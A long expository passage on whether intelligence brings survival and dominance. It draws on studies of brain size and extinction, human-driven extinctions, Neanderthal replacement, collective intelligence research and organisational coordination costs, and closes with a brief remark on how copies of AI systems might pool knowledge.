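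Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of danger among 314 species, across threats from farming and hunting to climate change. Asanbe used absolute brain mass, so this isn't quite the same test as one using relative brain size. Brain mass had its strongest effect under climate change, but species with short generations were in more danger from that threat, so slow reproduction is unlikely to explain why large-brained animals fared badly there.

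### The longer record

Large brains seem to have protected species from extinction. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Abelson's study of 224 species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago, all in the order of mammals that includes dogs, cats and weasels. Species with relatively larger brains were much less likely to die out in any given period. For an animal the size of a weasel, doubling the brain was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction. For the heaviest tenth of species, brain size made little difference.

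This is nearly the opposite of Abelson's results for living mammals, where small species with large brains fared worst. The contrast may be less firm than it looks, because the direction of the result can evidently depend on which mammals a study includes. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* reports an earlier analysis in which Abelson compared fossil carnivores with 147 living North American mammals. In both groups, large brains apparently favoured survival among animals under 10 kilograms. The disadvantage appeared in the later, larger sample of living species.

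Studies of birds agree that larger-brained groups have done well over evolutionary time but disagree about why. The number of species in a group grows at the rate

net growth = rate of new species − rate of extinction

and a large brain could help on either side. Sayol, Lapiedra and colleagues (2019), in *Larger brains spur species diversification in birds*, studied more than 1,900 species and concluded that relatively large brains mainly raised the rate at which new species formed. *Brain size dependent speciation and extinction rates in birds*, a 2025 preprint, used 2,291 living and fossil birds and concluded that large brains mainly lowered extinction.

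The difference between gaining species faster and losing fewer matters because only lower extinction would support the cognitive buffer. The two are hard to tell apart using living birds alone, which mostly show the net result. A group that gains 0.5 species per million years for each one it has, and loses 0.3, grows at the same net rate as one that gains 0.3 and loses 0.1. Fossils provide some record of the losses, so the 2025 result deserves more weight on extinction, although the fossil record of birds is patchy. Among perching birds, the order that includes crows and sparrows, species multiplied fastest within a narrow range of brain sizes, so a larger brain was not always better.

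### Why large brains might have stopped helping

Large brains could have helped species survive the older causes of extinction but become a liability under human pressure. A drought or hard winter puts a wild population at risk when it kills most of its members, and an animal that can find other food survives such a year. But if hunting removes a steady share of the population every year, the species' fate depends on how fast it can breed. The following figures for two imaginary species show how the same brain could have both effects.

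| | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Most births per 100 animals in a year | 60 | 25 |
| Ordinary deaths per 100 animals in a year | 30 | 10 |
| Fastest possible growth in a year | 30% | 15% |
| Share killed by a severe drought | 60% | 20% |
| Share left after two such droughts in a row | 16% | 64% |
| Growth if hunters also kill 20 in every 100 each year | 10% | −5% |

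The large-brained species is safer without hunters because its population never comes close to disappearing. When hunters are present, its population shrinks by 5 per cent a year, leaving about 8 per cent after fifty years, while the small-brained population can still grow. This reversal depends on hunters catching both species equally well. If the large-brained animals learned to avoid people, so that hunters killed only 12 in every 100, their population would grow by 3 per cent a year.

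Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that large brains don't appear to raise extinction risk in birds. In species whose chicks hatch helpless, parents and other adults share the feeding, and a larger brain doesn't reduce the number of young. This is what we should expect if large brains put animals at risk by slowing their breeding. Human pressure also creates opportunities for adaptable animals. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links birds' recent spread into cities to their relative brain size.

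Large-brained mammals survived the ice-age extinctions better than their relatives, and this is the hardest result to reconcile with the others. If human hunters largely caused those extinctions, large-brained mammals should have suffered most, since they presumably bred slowly then too. Hunters with spears may have been easier to learn about and avoid than people with guns, roads and farms. Earlier losses could also distort the modern comparison, which leaves out the large, small-brained species that coped worst with people because they are already extinct. The small-brained species that remain may be the ones that survive for other reasons, such as breeding fast.

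The studies also measure different things. Dembitzer and colleagues counted species that had died out, whereas the Red List estimates the risk to those still alive. A large-brained species could decline for decades, be rated at high risk and then recover because its last members learned to live near people. Nobody yet knows how often that will happen. For now, slow breeding explains the evidence on birds and hunted mammals fairly well, but it poorly explains the evidence on climate change and on primates.

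### Ants, bacteria and elephants

Some of the most successful forms of life have tiny brains or none. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. Their total dry weight is about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about 20 million and termites about 80 million. All land arthropods together weigh roughly as much as all people and their livestock.

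Microbes are far more numerous still. In *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity*, Louca, Mazel and colleagues (2019) call bacteria and archaea, both single-celled, the oldest and most widespread forms of life. *Carbon metabolic versatility underpins Bathyarchaeia ecological significance across the global deep subsurface* estimates that one group of archaea has 2 to 3.9 × 10^28 cells in the sediments along the edges of continents. This is about 7 to 13 per cent of all the microbes beneath the seafloor, so the total there must be about 3 × 10^29. That is about thirty billion microbes for every arthropod in the soil, not counting those on land or in the sea itself.

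If lasting power meant surviving in large numbers almost everywhere, these figures would show that it doesn't require intelligence. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) attribute the success of ants to their colonies, their partnerships with other organisms, and how easily their bodies and diets evolve. None of these requires individual ants to be intelligent, although a colony may be able to solve problems that its members can't. Bacteria had been reproducing for billions of years before brains evolved.

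Ecologists sometimes use "dominate" in this sense. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* applies the word to places such as a forest in Florida, where ants were nearly ten times as numerous as other invertebrates. But counting individuals favours small creatures, because the food that supports one elephant could support millions of ants. Comparing total weight is fairer, but still reveals little about which species prevails in a conflict. According to the blog Do the Math, humans make up 2.5 per cent of the weight of all animals and 0.01 per cent of the weight of all life, yet dominate almost everything else. Cattle and chickens are the clearest evidence that abundance is a poor measure of dominance, since there are billions of them but people decide where they live, what they eat and when they die.

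Abundance is therefore a reasonable measure of a species' ability to survive, but a poor measure of its power over others. Elephants rarely come into conflict with moths or gnats, so comparing them can't show which animals win conflicts. The comparison does show that an animal can be much more intelligent than the creatures around it without having any control over them, since an elephant has no way to make gnats obey it and no use for their obedience.

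A proper test of dominance would need species that want the same things. Dembitzer and colleagues mention one possible example, the hypothesis that dingoes drove the Tasmanian devil and the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, from mainland Australia partly because dingoes had larger brains. But people brought dingoes to Australia, and dingoes can hunt in packs, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better brain from the effects of help from people and other dingoes.

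## When humans became dominant, and over what

The dates when humans gained power over other animals can help distinguish between the first two explanations. If better brains were enough, human power should have grown as brains grew and levelled off when they stopped. If power came from cumulative culture, most of it should have come after brains stopped growing, and its growth should have kept speeding up. Brain growth is fairly easy to date. Four million years ago, hominins (humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) had brains of less than 500 cubic centimetres. Brains reached roughly their present size several hundred thousand years ago and have not grown much since. Power is harder to date, because it depends on which animals we consider.

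### Rivals for meat in East Africa

Early hominins and large predators both wanted meat, so their history is a better test of dominance than a comparison of animals that don't compete for food, such as elephants and moths. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) examines 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species that lived in East Africa during the past four million years. Only nine still live there. The others included sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant relatives of the otter.

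The researchers first estimated extinction rates separately for carnivores above and below 21 kilograms. Large carnivores depend on a few big kills, so they lose a lot of food when a carcass is stolen, while small ones catch many small animals and eat them quickly. The extinction rate rose steeply for large carnivores but stayed constant for four million years for small ones.

Faurby and colleagues then looked for something that could explain the rise. In their best model using hominin brains, the extinction rate followed a straight line:

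μ(t) = a + b · B(t)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of extinctions per species per million years at time t, B(t) is average hominin brain volume, and a and b are constants fitted to the fossils. Other models replaced brain volume with temperature, rainfall, water shortage or forest cover. Another set let the extinction rate jump at some date without specifying a cause. This last comparison is important because almost anything that rises over time will do better than a constant rate. Only the models using brain volume and forest cover did better than those with unexplained jumps.

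But the forests were shrinking while brains were growing. In a linear fit, one accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87), so the fossils alone couldn't show which of them mattered.

Comparing regions of present-day Africa can separate the effect of forest cover from that of brain size, because forest cover differs between regions and brain size doesn't. Faurby and colleagues divided the continent into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and calculated the share of carnivore species in each that weighed more than 21 kilograms. They compared this share with climate, forest cover and the "human footprint", an index of human pressure on the land. The table gives the change in the share, in standard deviations, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each factor.

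| Factor | Simple regression | Allowing for similarity between neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Human footprint | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| Forest cover | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Temperature | −0.05 | +0.02 |

Forest cover has a small effect, and its direction depends on the method. Faurby and colleagues then combined these present-day effects with the changes in climate and vegetation over the four million years. Rainfall should have moved the share of large carnivores by about one percentage point, and forest cover by much less, but the actual share fell steadily. In North America, where forests also retreated but hominins were absent until very late, the share rose slightly, from 34–37 per cent to 42–43 per cent.

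This test weakens the case for forests, but the map includes only carnivores that survive today. If the species that most needed trees died out long ago, the map will understate the past effect of losing trees. The effect of the human footprint also shrinks by two-thirds once the analysis allows for neighbouring squares. The footprint index reflects modern pressures such as farms and roads, so it is weak evidence about the effect of hominins with stone tools.

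Even if hominins were responsible, the study can't show that their intelligence was the reason. Their numbers, tools and appetite for meat may all have grown along with their brains, and any of these would fit the same data. Faurby and colleagues suggest that cleverer hominins ate a wider range of foods, became more numerous and so took more meat in total.

They think hominins began by scavenging and by driving predators off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches. Models in which brain size started to matter only after a later date, such as the spread of stone tools, fitted somewhat worse. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues that early hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals for themselves. Some also ate much larger animals, since Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026) report in *Earliest evidence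 of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* that hominins there cut up elephants, though butchery alone doesn't show who or what killed them.

Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reject the idea in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*. They argue that such studies rest on problematic data analysis, and that the case is much weaker once longer-term environmental changes are considered. Research on African plant-eaters gives them some support. SciTechDaily's *Africa's Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans Could Hunt* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,327 fossil records from the past 23 million years. The giants declined mainly because new species formed too slowly to replace the old ones, and the decline began long before anyone could hunt them. But Faurby and colleagues studied carnivores, and they did find a rise in extinction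 itself. Their result is still best treated as a serious possibility. If right, it is the best evidence in the record that human power grew in step with human brains.

### The largest animals disappear

Much clearer signs of human power appear within roughly the past 60,000 years, long after brains had reached their present size. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived in recent geological time, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among the losses. Very few small animals and plants went extinct, and no earlier wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large species.

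Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Losses in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Those in Madagascar peaked about 1,000 years ago, and those in New Zealand about 600 years ago. In places that no earlier hominin had reached, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside hominins the longest, lost the fewest species.

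Svenning and colleagues doubt that climate was a major cause of the extinctions. Large animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some colder than the last. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical regions, so the end of the ice age should not have deprived them of suitable habitat. Spores of fungi that grow on dung show that large animals were declining in eastern North America before the sudden cold spell that some researchers blame. Mastodons, an elephant-like group, were maturing younger shortly before they vanished, which suggests that they had enough to eat.

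Other researchers remain unconvinced. *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent, sophisticated analyses, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. Rhys Lemoine, who led the second, is also an author of the 2024 review. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable, and notes that direct estimates of extinction dates are scarce.

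Direct evidence of hunting is patchy too. Popular Archeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths* reports a 2026 study by Ben Potter and colleagues, who found that early Americans preferred mammoths and giant ground sloths to smaller game such as deer. They carried spears, darts and butchery tools but apparently nothing for trapping small animals. *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026), in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports research suggesting that scavengers could have left the tools found beside mammoth bones. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea. *Australia’s First Peoples* concludes that a bone from Australia's Mammoth Cave that had looked like evidence of butchery was probably cut after it had dried out or turned into a fossil.

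The genes of surviving animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on kill sites. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 living species of large mammal, and found that 91 per cent had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* explained them better than climate did. The study estimates that the total weight of large wild animals has fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years.

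The worldwide pattern makes people the most likely main cause of the extinctions, though climate may have determined when some species finally disappeared. Early humans had enormous effects on other animals well before they could manage them, and they could wipe out a species without meaning to. Suppose that a region has 10,000 mammoths and that hunters kill just enough to shrink the herd by 0.5 per cent a year. After thirty years about 14 per cent of the mammoths are gone, which a hunter might put down to bad luck. After a thousand years only 67 are left. The hunters never wanted the mammoths gone, and they lost a source of food.

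Culture explains the dates of the extinctions better than brains alone do. The people who reached New Zealand and wiped out its giant flightless birds, the moas, had ocean-going canoes, but their brains were no bigger than those of people in Africa 100,000 years earlier. Neanderthals and other archaic humans could also hunt very large animals, yet only the spread of modern humans caused widespread extinctions. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in culture and population density.

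The first explanation could still hold if brains improved without growing. Fossil skulls suggest that the human brain kept changing shape until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Such a change could explain the first extinctions outside Africa, but it does not easily explain the later rise of farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, after tens of thousands of years of living largely apart. A recent improvement in one population's brains would not have reached all the others in time.

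Human population growth also sped up without any increase in brain size. About 12,000 years ago, just before farming began, there were perhaps five million people. The population then doubled about every 1,600 years on average until it reached a billion around 1800. The three doublings since then took about 75 years each on average. Brains were still necessary, since no chimpanzee has built a canoe or planted a field, but human brains were capable of such things long before humans gained most of their power.

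### Large brains, small numbers

For most of that time humans were rare. Geneticists can estimate how rare from the differences between living people's DNA. In a population of constant size with N breeding members, two copies of the same stretch of DNA differ on average at a share π of their positions, where

π = 4Nμ

and μ is the chance of a new mutation at each position in a generation. Two human copies differ at roughly one position in a thousand, and μ is about 1.25 in a hundred million. So N is 0.001 / (4 × 0.0000000125), or 20,000. Other assumptions give figures nearer 10,000. This is a long-run average that gives extra weight to the leanest times, and the true head count would have been several times larger. It is still a small number for a species with such a large brain. Chimpanzees, of which only a few hundred thousand remain, have more genetic variety than all eight billion people.

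Our ancestors may once have come close to dying out. In 2023 the geneticist Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated from the DNA of about 3,000 living people that the ancestral population crashed around 930,000 years ago and stayed at about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists have since argued that the crash is an artefact of the method, because histories without it fit the data at least as well. Even if the crash was real, the estimate covers only the population that left descendants today, and other hominins could have been thriving elsewhere. The estimate is too doubtful to rely on much, but the case for long periods of small numbers doesn't depend on it.

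### The other humans

About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with several other kinds of human. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and their relatives the Denisovans lived further east. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. All of these have died out, although some of their genes survive in living people. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, so a large brain evidently did not guarantee survival.

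Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe. One explanation is that modern humans were more intelligent because of how their brains were organised. Researchers have pointed to differences in brain shape and in genes that affect nerve cell growth, but nobody can test how well a Neanderthal reasoned. Another explanation is cultural. Modern humans seem to have maintained wider networks of contact, so they could draw on more people's inventions and get help from further away when food ran short.

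Other explanations do not depend on a difference in ability. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and some of them were badly inbred. A run of bad years or a shortage of mates could wipe out such groups one by one. The newcomers may have brought diseases. Sharp swings in climate may have broken up the Neanderthals' range, although Neanderthals had survived severe cold before. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa typically get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so part of the population may also have merged with the newcomers.

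The biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals through chance and migration, without being more able. In their model, a band occasionally dies out and another band, chosen at random, fills its place. In a closed region, a species that starts with 10 per cent of the bands has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with all of them. But if new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa and no Neanderthals go the other way, modern humans are certain to take over eventually. Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a baseline for testing other explanations. The model does not explain why migration ran mostly one way, which might reflect modern humans' larger numbers or better tools.

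Modern humans also failed several times before they succeeded. Some were living in what is now Israel around 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals occupied the area later. Some of the first modern humans in Europe, who had reached Germany by about 45,000 years ago, have no living descendants. These failures would be odd if superior intelligence had decided the outcome. Population size, accumulated know-how and luck explain them more easily, but the evidence is too limited to rule out a difference in intelligence.

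### What humans control today

Among large mammals, human dominance is now almost complete. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total living weight of the world's mammals in 2023:

| Group | Weight (million tonnes) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and other domesticated mammals | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

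Domestic dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. The figures for wild species are rough, but domestic mammals outweigh wild ones by so much that even a large error would hardly affect the comparison.

Humans are dominant over the remaining large wild animals in the full sense, because the animals' fate depends heavily on what people decide. Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47 per cent of living mammal species of 10 kilograms or more are at risk of extinction. Yet Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800 per cent since the 1960s, largely because people became more tolerant of them.

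Humans have had less success controlling smaller creatures. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year despite more than a century of efforts to stop it. Bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. Rats, cockroaches and locusts persist almost everywhere people want to be rid of them. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and within a century there were hundreds of millions. The government introduced a virus in 1950 that killed most of them, but the survivors' descendants were more resistant, and numbers recovered. People have deliberately eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest.

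These are real conflicts, and humans don't reliably win them. The species that beat humans breed fast, which lets them replace their losses and evolve resistance to each new weapon. Humans dominate animals that are large, slow to breed and easy to find. This is much narrower than dominating nature, and the difference matters for any argument that treats human dominance as proof of what intelligence can do.

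### How long it has lasted

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, though estimates vary widely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Human dominance has lasted about 50,000 to 60,000 years, or 5 to 6 per cent of a typical species' lifespan, if we date it from the first big losses of large animals outside Africa, and about 1 per cent if we date it from farming. By weight, humans became dominant even more recently. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that in 1850 wild mammals, including whales, still weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined.

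Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence of staying power. If species died out at a constant rate and lasted a million years on average, the chance that one would survive for t years would be

e^(−t/1,000,000)

This comes to 95 per cent for 50,000 years and 74 per cent for 300,000 years. Most mammal species would have lasted this long without any special advantage.

Humans have a more impressive record of dominance than of survival. Their lead over other large animals has widened over the past 50,000 years, or about 2,000 generations, which is far longer than any empire has lasted. Robin Hanson's explanation, that other animals can't copy what humans know, fits this well. But it also means that humans have not faced a rival able to learn from them, at least since the Neanderthals disappeared. The longest-lasting human species was *Homo erectus*, which survived about six times as long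 as ours has so far, with a brain roughly two-thirds the size.

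## Whether groups think better than individuals

Humans gained their power over other animals in groups, since no lone hunter could have wiped out the mammoths. If a group can think much better than its individual members, a well-organised group could outwit a rival whose members are cleverer.

*Collective intelligence in teams* describes two lines of research that define group intelligence differently. In one, a group is intelligent if it performs well across many kinds of task. In the other, it is intelligent if it shows synergy, meaning that its members do better together than apart. A committee of Nobel laureates might do well on many kinds of task and still do worse than its best member would alone. Researchers call it weak synergy when a group beats its average member, and strong synergy when it at least matches its best one.

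### Majority votes

The simplest way for a group to outdo its members is to vote. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when this succeeds. Suppose that n judges, an odd number, each have a probability p of being right, and that one judge's errors have no connection with another's. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Voting also magnifies weakness. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

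Real judges read the same newspapers and fall for the same tricks. Suppose that on 70 of every 100 questions, each judge has a 75 per cent chance of being right. On the other 30, a popular misconception cuts that chance to 25 per cent. A single judge is still right 60 per cent of the time, but adding judges helps far less than it would if their errors were independent.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconceptions |
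|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

A large crowd will almost certainly get the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy can never exceed 70 per cent.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people in over 75 countries who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. A vote can go wrong in chess because the best move in a difficult position is often one that most players would overlook. If 40 per cent of the voters find it and the rest prefer the same natural-looking mistake, the mistake gets the most votes however many people take part.

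The World nevertheless played far better than its typical voter would have, and Kasparov found the game very hard. Four young experts recommended moves, and the voters often followed one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, who worked with other strong players on an online message board. The World's strength therefore came largely from a few good analysts and the voters' willingness to trust them. One game isn't enough to measure how strong the crowd was, but it does show that tens of thousands of ordinary players together don't equal one great player.

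### Groups against their best member

Most experiments have found that groups outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists studies going back to 1924. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved logical puzzles much more often than people working alone, partly because members rejected each other's wrong suggestions. Groups in a 1938 study were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

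Such results don't always require collective thinking. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four solves it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. The group will look much smarter than an individual as long as the others recognise the right answer when they hear it.

A fairer test compares a group with the same number of people working separately. Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Task Space*, with 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best individual on only 5. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better, depending on the task and its difficulty.

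The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could check that an answer was correct. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* gives the example of making words from a set of letters, where everyone can immediately see that a word is valid. Groups did poorly at choosing an advertising slogan, because nobody could prove which one was best and members disagreed. Groups also had an advantage on tasks that divide easily into parts.

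*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites earlier research for the stronger claim that teams almost always beat their best member once a task becomes complex. Hu and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule. The groups' advantage grew in harder versions of a task about assigning students to rooms, but shrank in harder versions of the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Failing to beat the best individual matters less in practice, though, because an employer often can't tell in advance who that will be.

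### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for the correlations among tests. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, and tested 699 people in groups of two to five.

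In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. The pattern was almost the same in a second study of 152 groups.

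Woolley and colleagues then gave each group a further task. In the first study, groups played checkers against a computer. Their success had a correlation of 0.52 with their collective intelligence scores, but only 0.18 with their members' average intelligence. In the second study, the task was an architectural design problem. The intelligence of people who worked alone had a correlation of 0.33 with their results, but the average intelligence of a group's members again had a correlation of only 0.18 with the group's results, too weak to distinguish from chance.

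Across both studies, collective intelligence had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26). It was also higher in groups with more women, mostly because women did better on the eyes test, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

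These findings don't show that intelligent members are unimportant. With only 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. Random assignment also makes groups similar in average intelligence. Individual IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the standard deviation of the averages of random groups of three is 15/√3, or about 8.7. Employers and armies select their members, so real groups can differ much more than these did, and intelligence may then matter more.

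### The dispute over the factor

Other researchers soon questioned whether the factor exists. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suggested two ways the correlations could be misleading. A group that isn't trying will do badly on every task, which makes unrelated tasks look connected. The data were also nested, meaning some observations belonged to larger clusters. If some groups came from a noisy classroom, for example, they might all score lower on every task.

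Bates and Gupta accepted that a general factor exists but attributed it to the members' own intelligence. Their paper, *Smart groups of smart people*, reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, which would account for only about 2 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since members' IQ would matter more on tasks that resemble IQ tests. Bates and Gupta used several of these, including word puzzles and pattern completion, while Woolley and colleagues also used tasks such as typing and planning a shopping trip.

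In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. Pooling the studies gave a correlation of 0.26 between collective intelligence and success at a further task, but only 0.06 for members' average IQ, though the second figure rests on just five samples. They also report that three earlier and larger meta-analyses of group performance gave an average correlation of 0.28 with members' IQ. On that evidence, average IQ predicts a group's success about as well as the collective intelligence score does.

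The largest analysis in favour of the factor is *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combines 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. It again found a single factor, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), the way members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill for predicting a group's score. But researchers measured teamwork by observing the groups as they worked, and such a measure is bound to be more closely linked to the group's score than a test people took alone. Woolley also co-wrote the analysis, which covers only studies that used her team's own set of tests.

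Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted their results better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and divided the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. This refines the theory but isn't an independent replication.

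*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026) examined whether a particular mix of people adds anything beyond their individual traits. In three datasets of foraging and tracking tasks, any such effect was very small, adding at most 0.06 to the correlation between predicted and actual performance. The tasks lasted 2 to 15 minutes and required little discussion, so the result may not apply to a committee or a research team.

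There is fairly strong evidence that groups differ in how well they work together. The evidence that this has little to do with how clever their members are is much weaker, because it depends heavily on one team's choice of tasks.

### What size costs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 possible working relationships and fifty have 1,225. The software engineer Frederick Brooks used this fact in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and must spend half an hour of their own time on each colleague. The total left for useful work is

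n · (40 − 0.5 · (n − 1)) hours

Ten people get 355 useful hours of work done, forty get 820 done, and sixty get only 630 done. Beyond 41 people, each new member takes up more of the group's time than they contribute.

Organisations avoid this by dividing people into departments and passing information through managers. If everyone reports to a single coordinator, fifty people need only 49 links. But the coordinator can't absorb everything the other 49 know, and can mislead them all by misunderstanding something.

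Members may also want different things. A salesperson who earns a commission may promise a product that the engineers can't build, and a manager may hide bad news to protect a promotion. A group can have the knowledge it needs and still choose badly, because the members who have it benefit from keeping it to themselves.

Even people with the same aim make less effort when they share responsibility. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. The participants made about 74 per cent as much noise when they believed five others were shouting with them as when they believed they were alone. They were shouting alone both times, so poor coordination can't explain the difference. The same problem can arise when several people check a colleague's work, because each may assume that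 another will catch the mistake.

Such costs help explain why a large company isn't simply a more intelligent version of a person. A company can build an airliner, which no individual could. Yet a commenter on AI Impacts' survey notes that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons another mistake that many outsiders had recognised for years. An ordinary chess player, by contrast, can't find such obvious mistakes in a modern chess program's play.

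### What an organisation keeps

A good organisation's advantage can outlast the people who created it. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, only about 12 per cent of the original members remain after twenty years. But nine-tenths stay each year, so newcomers always have experienced colleagues to learn from. The organisation also keeps its manuals, records, equipment and customers. Cumulative culture works in much the same way, although an organisation can also decide what to write down and whom to train.

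This memory fails when records are poor and too many experts leave at once. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Engineers spent years recovering the process and eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had never understood. The United States had lost a skill much as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, though it had far more money and expertise to recover it.

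### Whether AI systems could combine better

AI systems might avoid many of the problems that limit human groups. A company that needs a thousand accountants must find and train each one, but a developer can train one AI system and copy it a thousand times. If one copy learns something useful, the developer can in principle give that knowledge to all the others. Copies don't retire and don't have to compete for promotion. AI Impacts adds that nobody can separate a human mind into modules and recombine them, which limits how people can build an organisation.

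Copies, though, tend to make the same mistakes. Voting helps when errors are independent, so a hundred copies that misread a question in the same way are no better than one. Copying should therefore help most when a job can be divided into many parts, and least when a group needs a second opinion.

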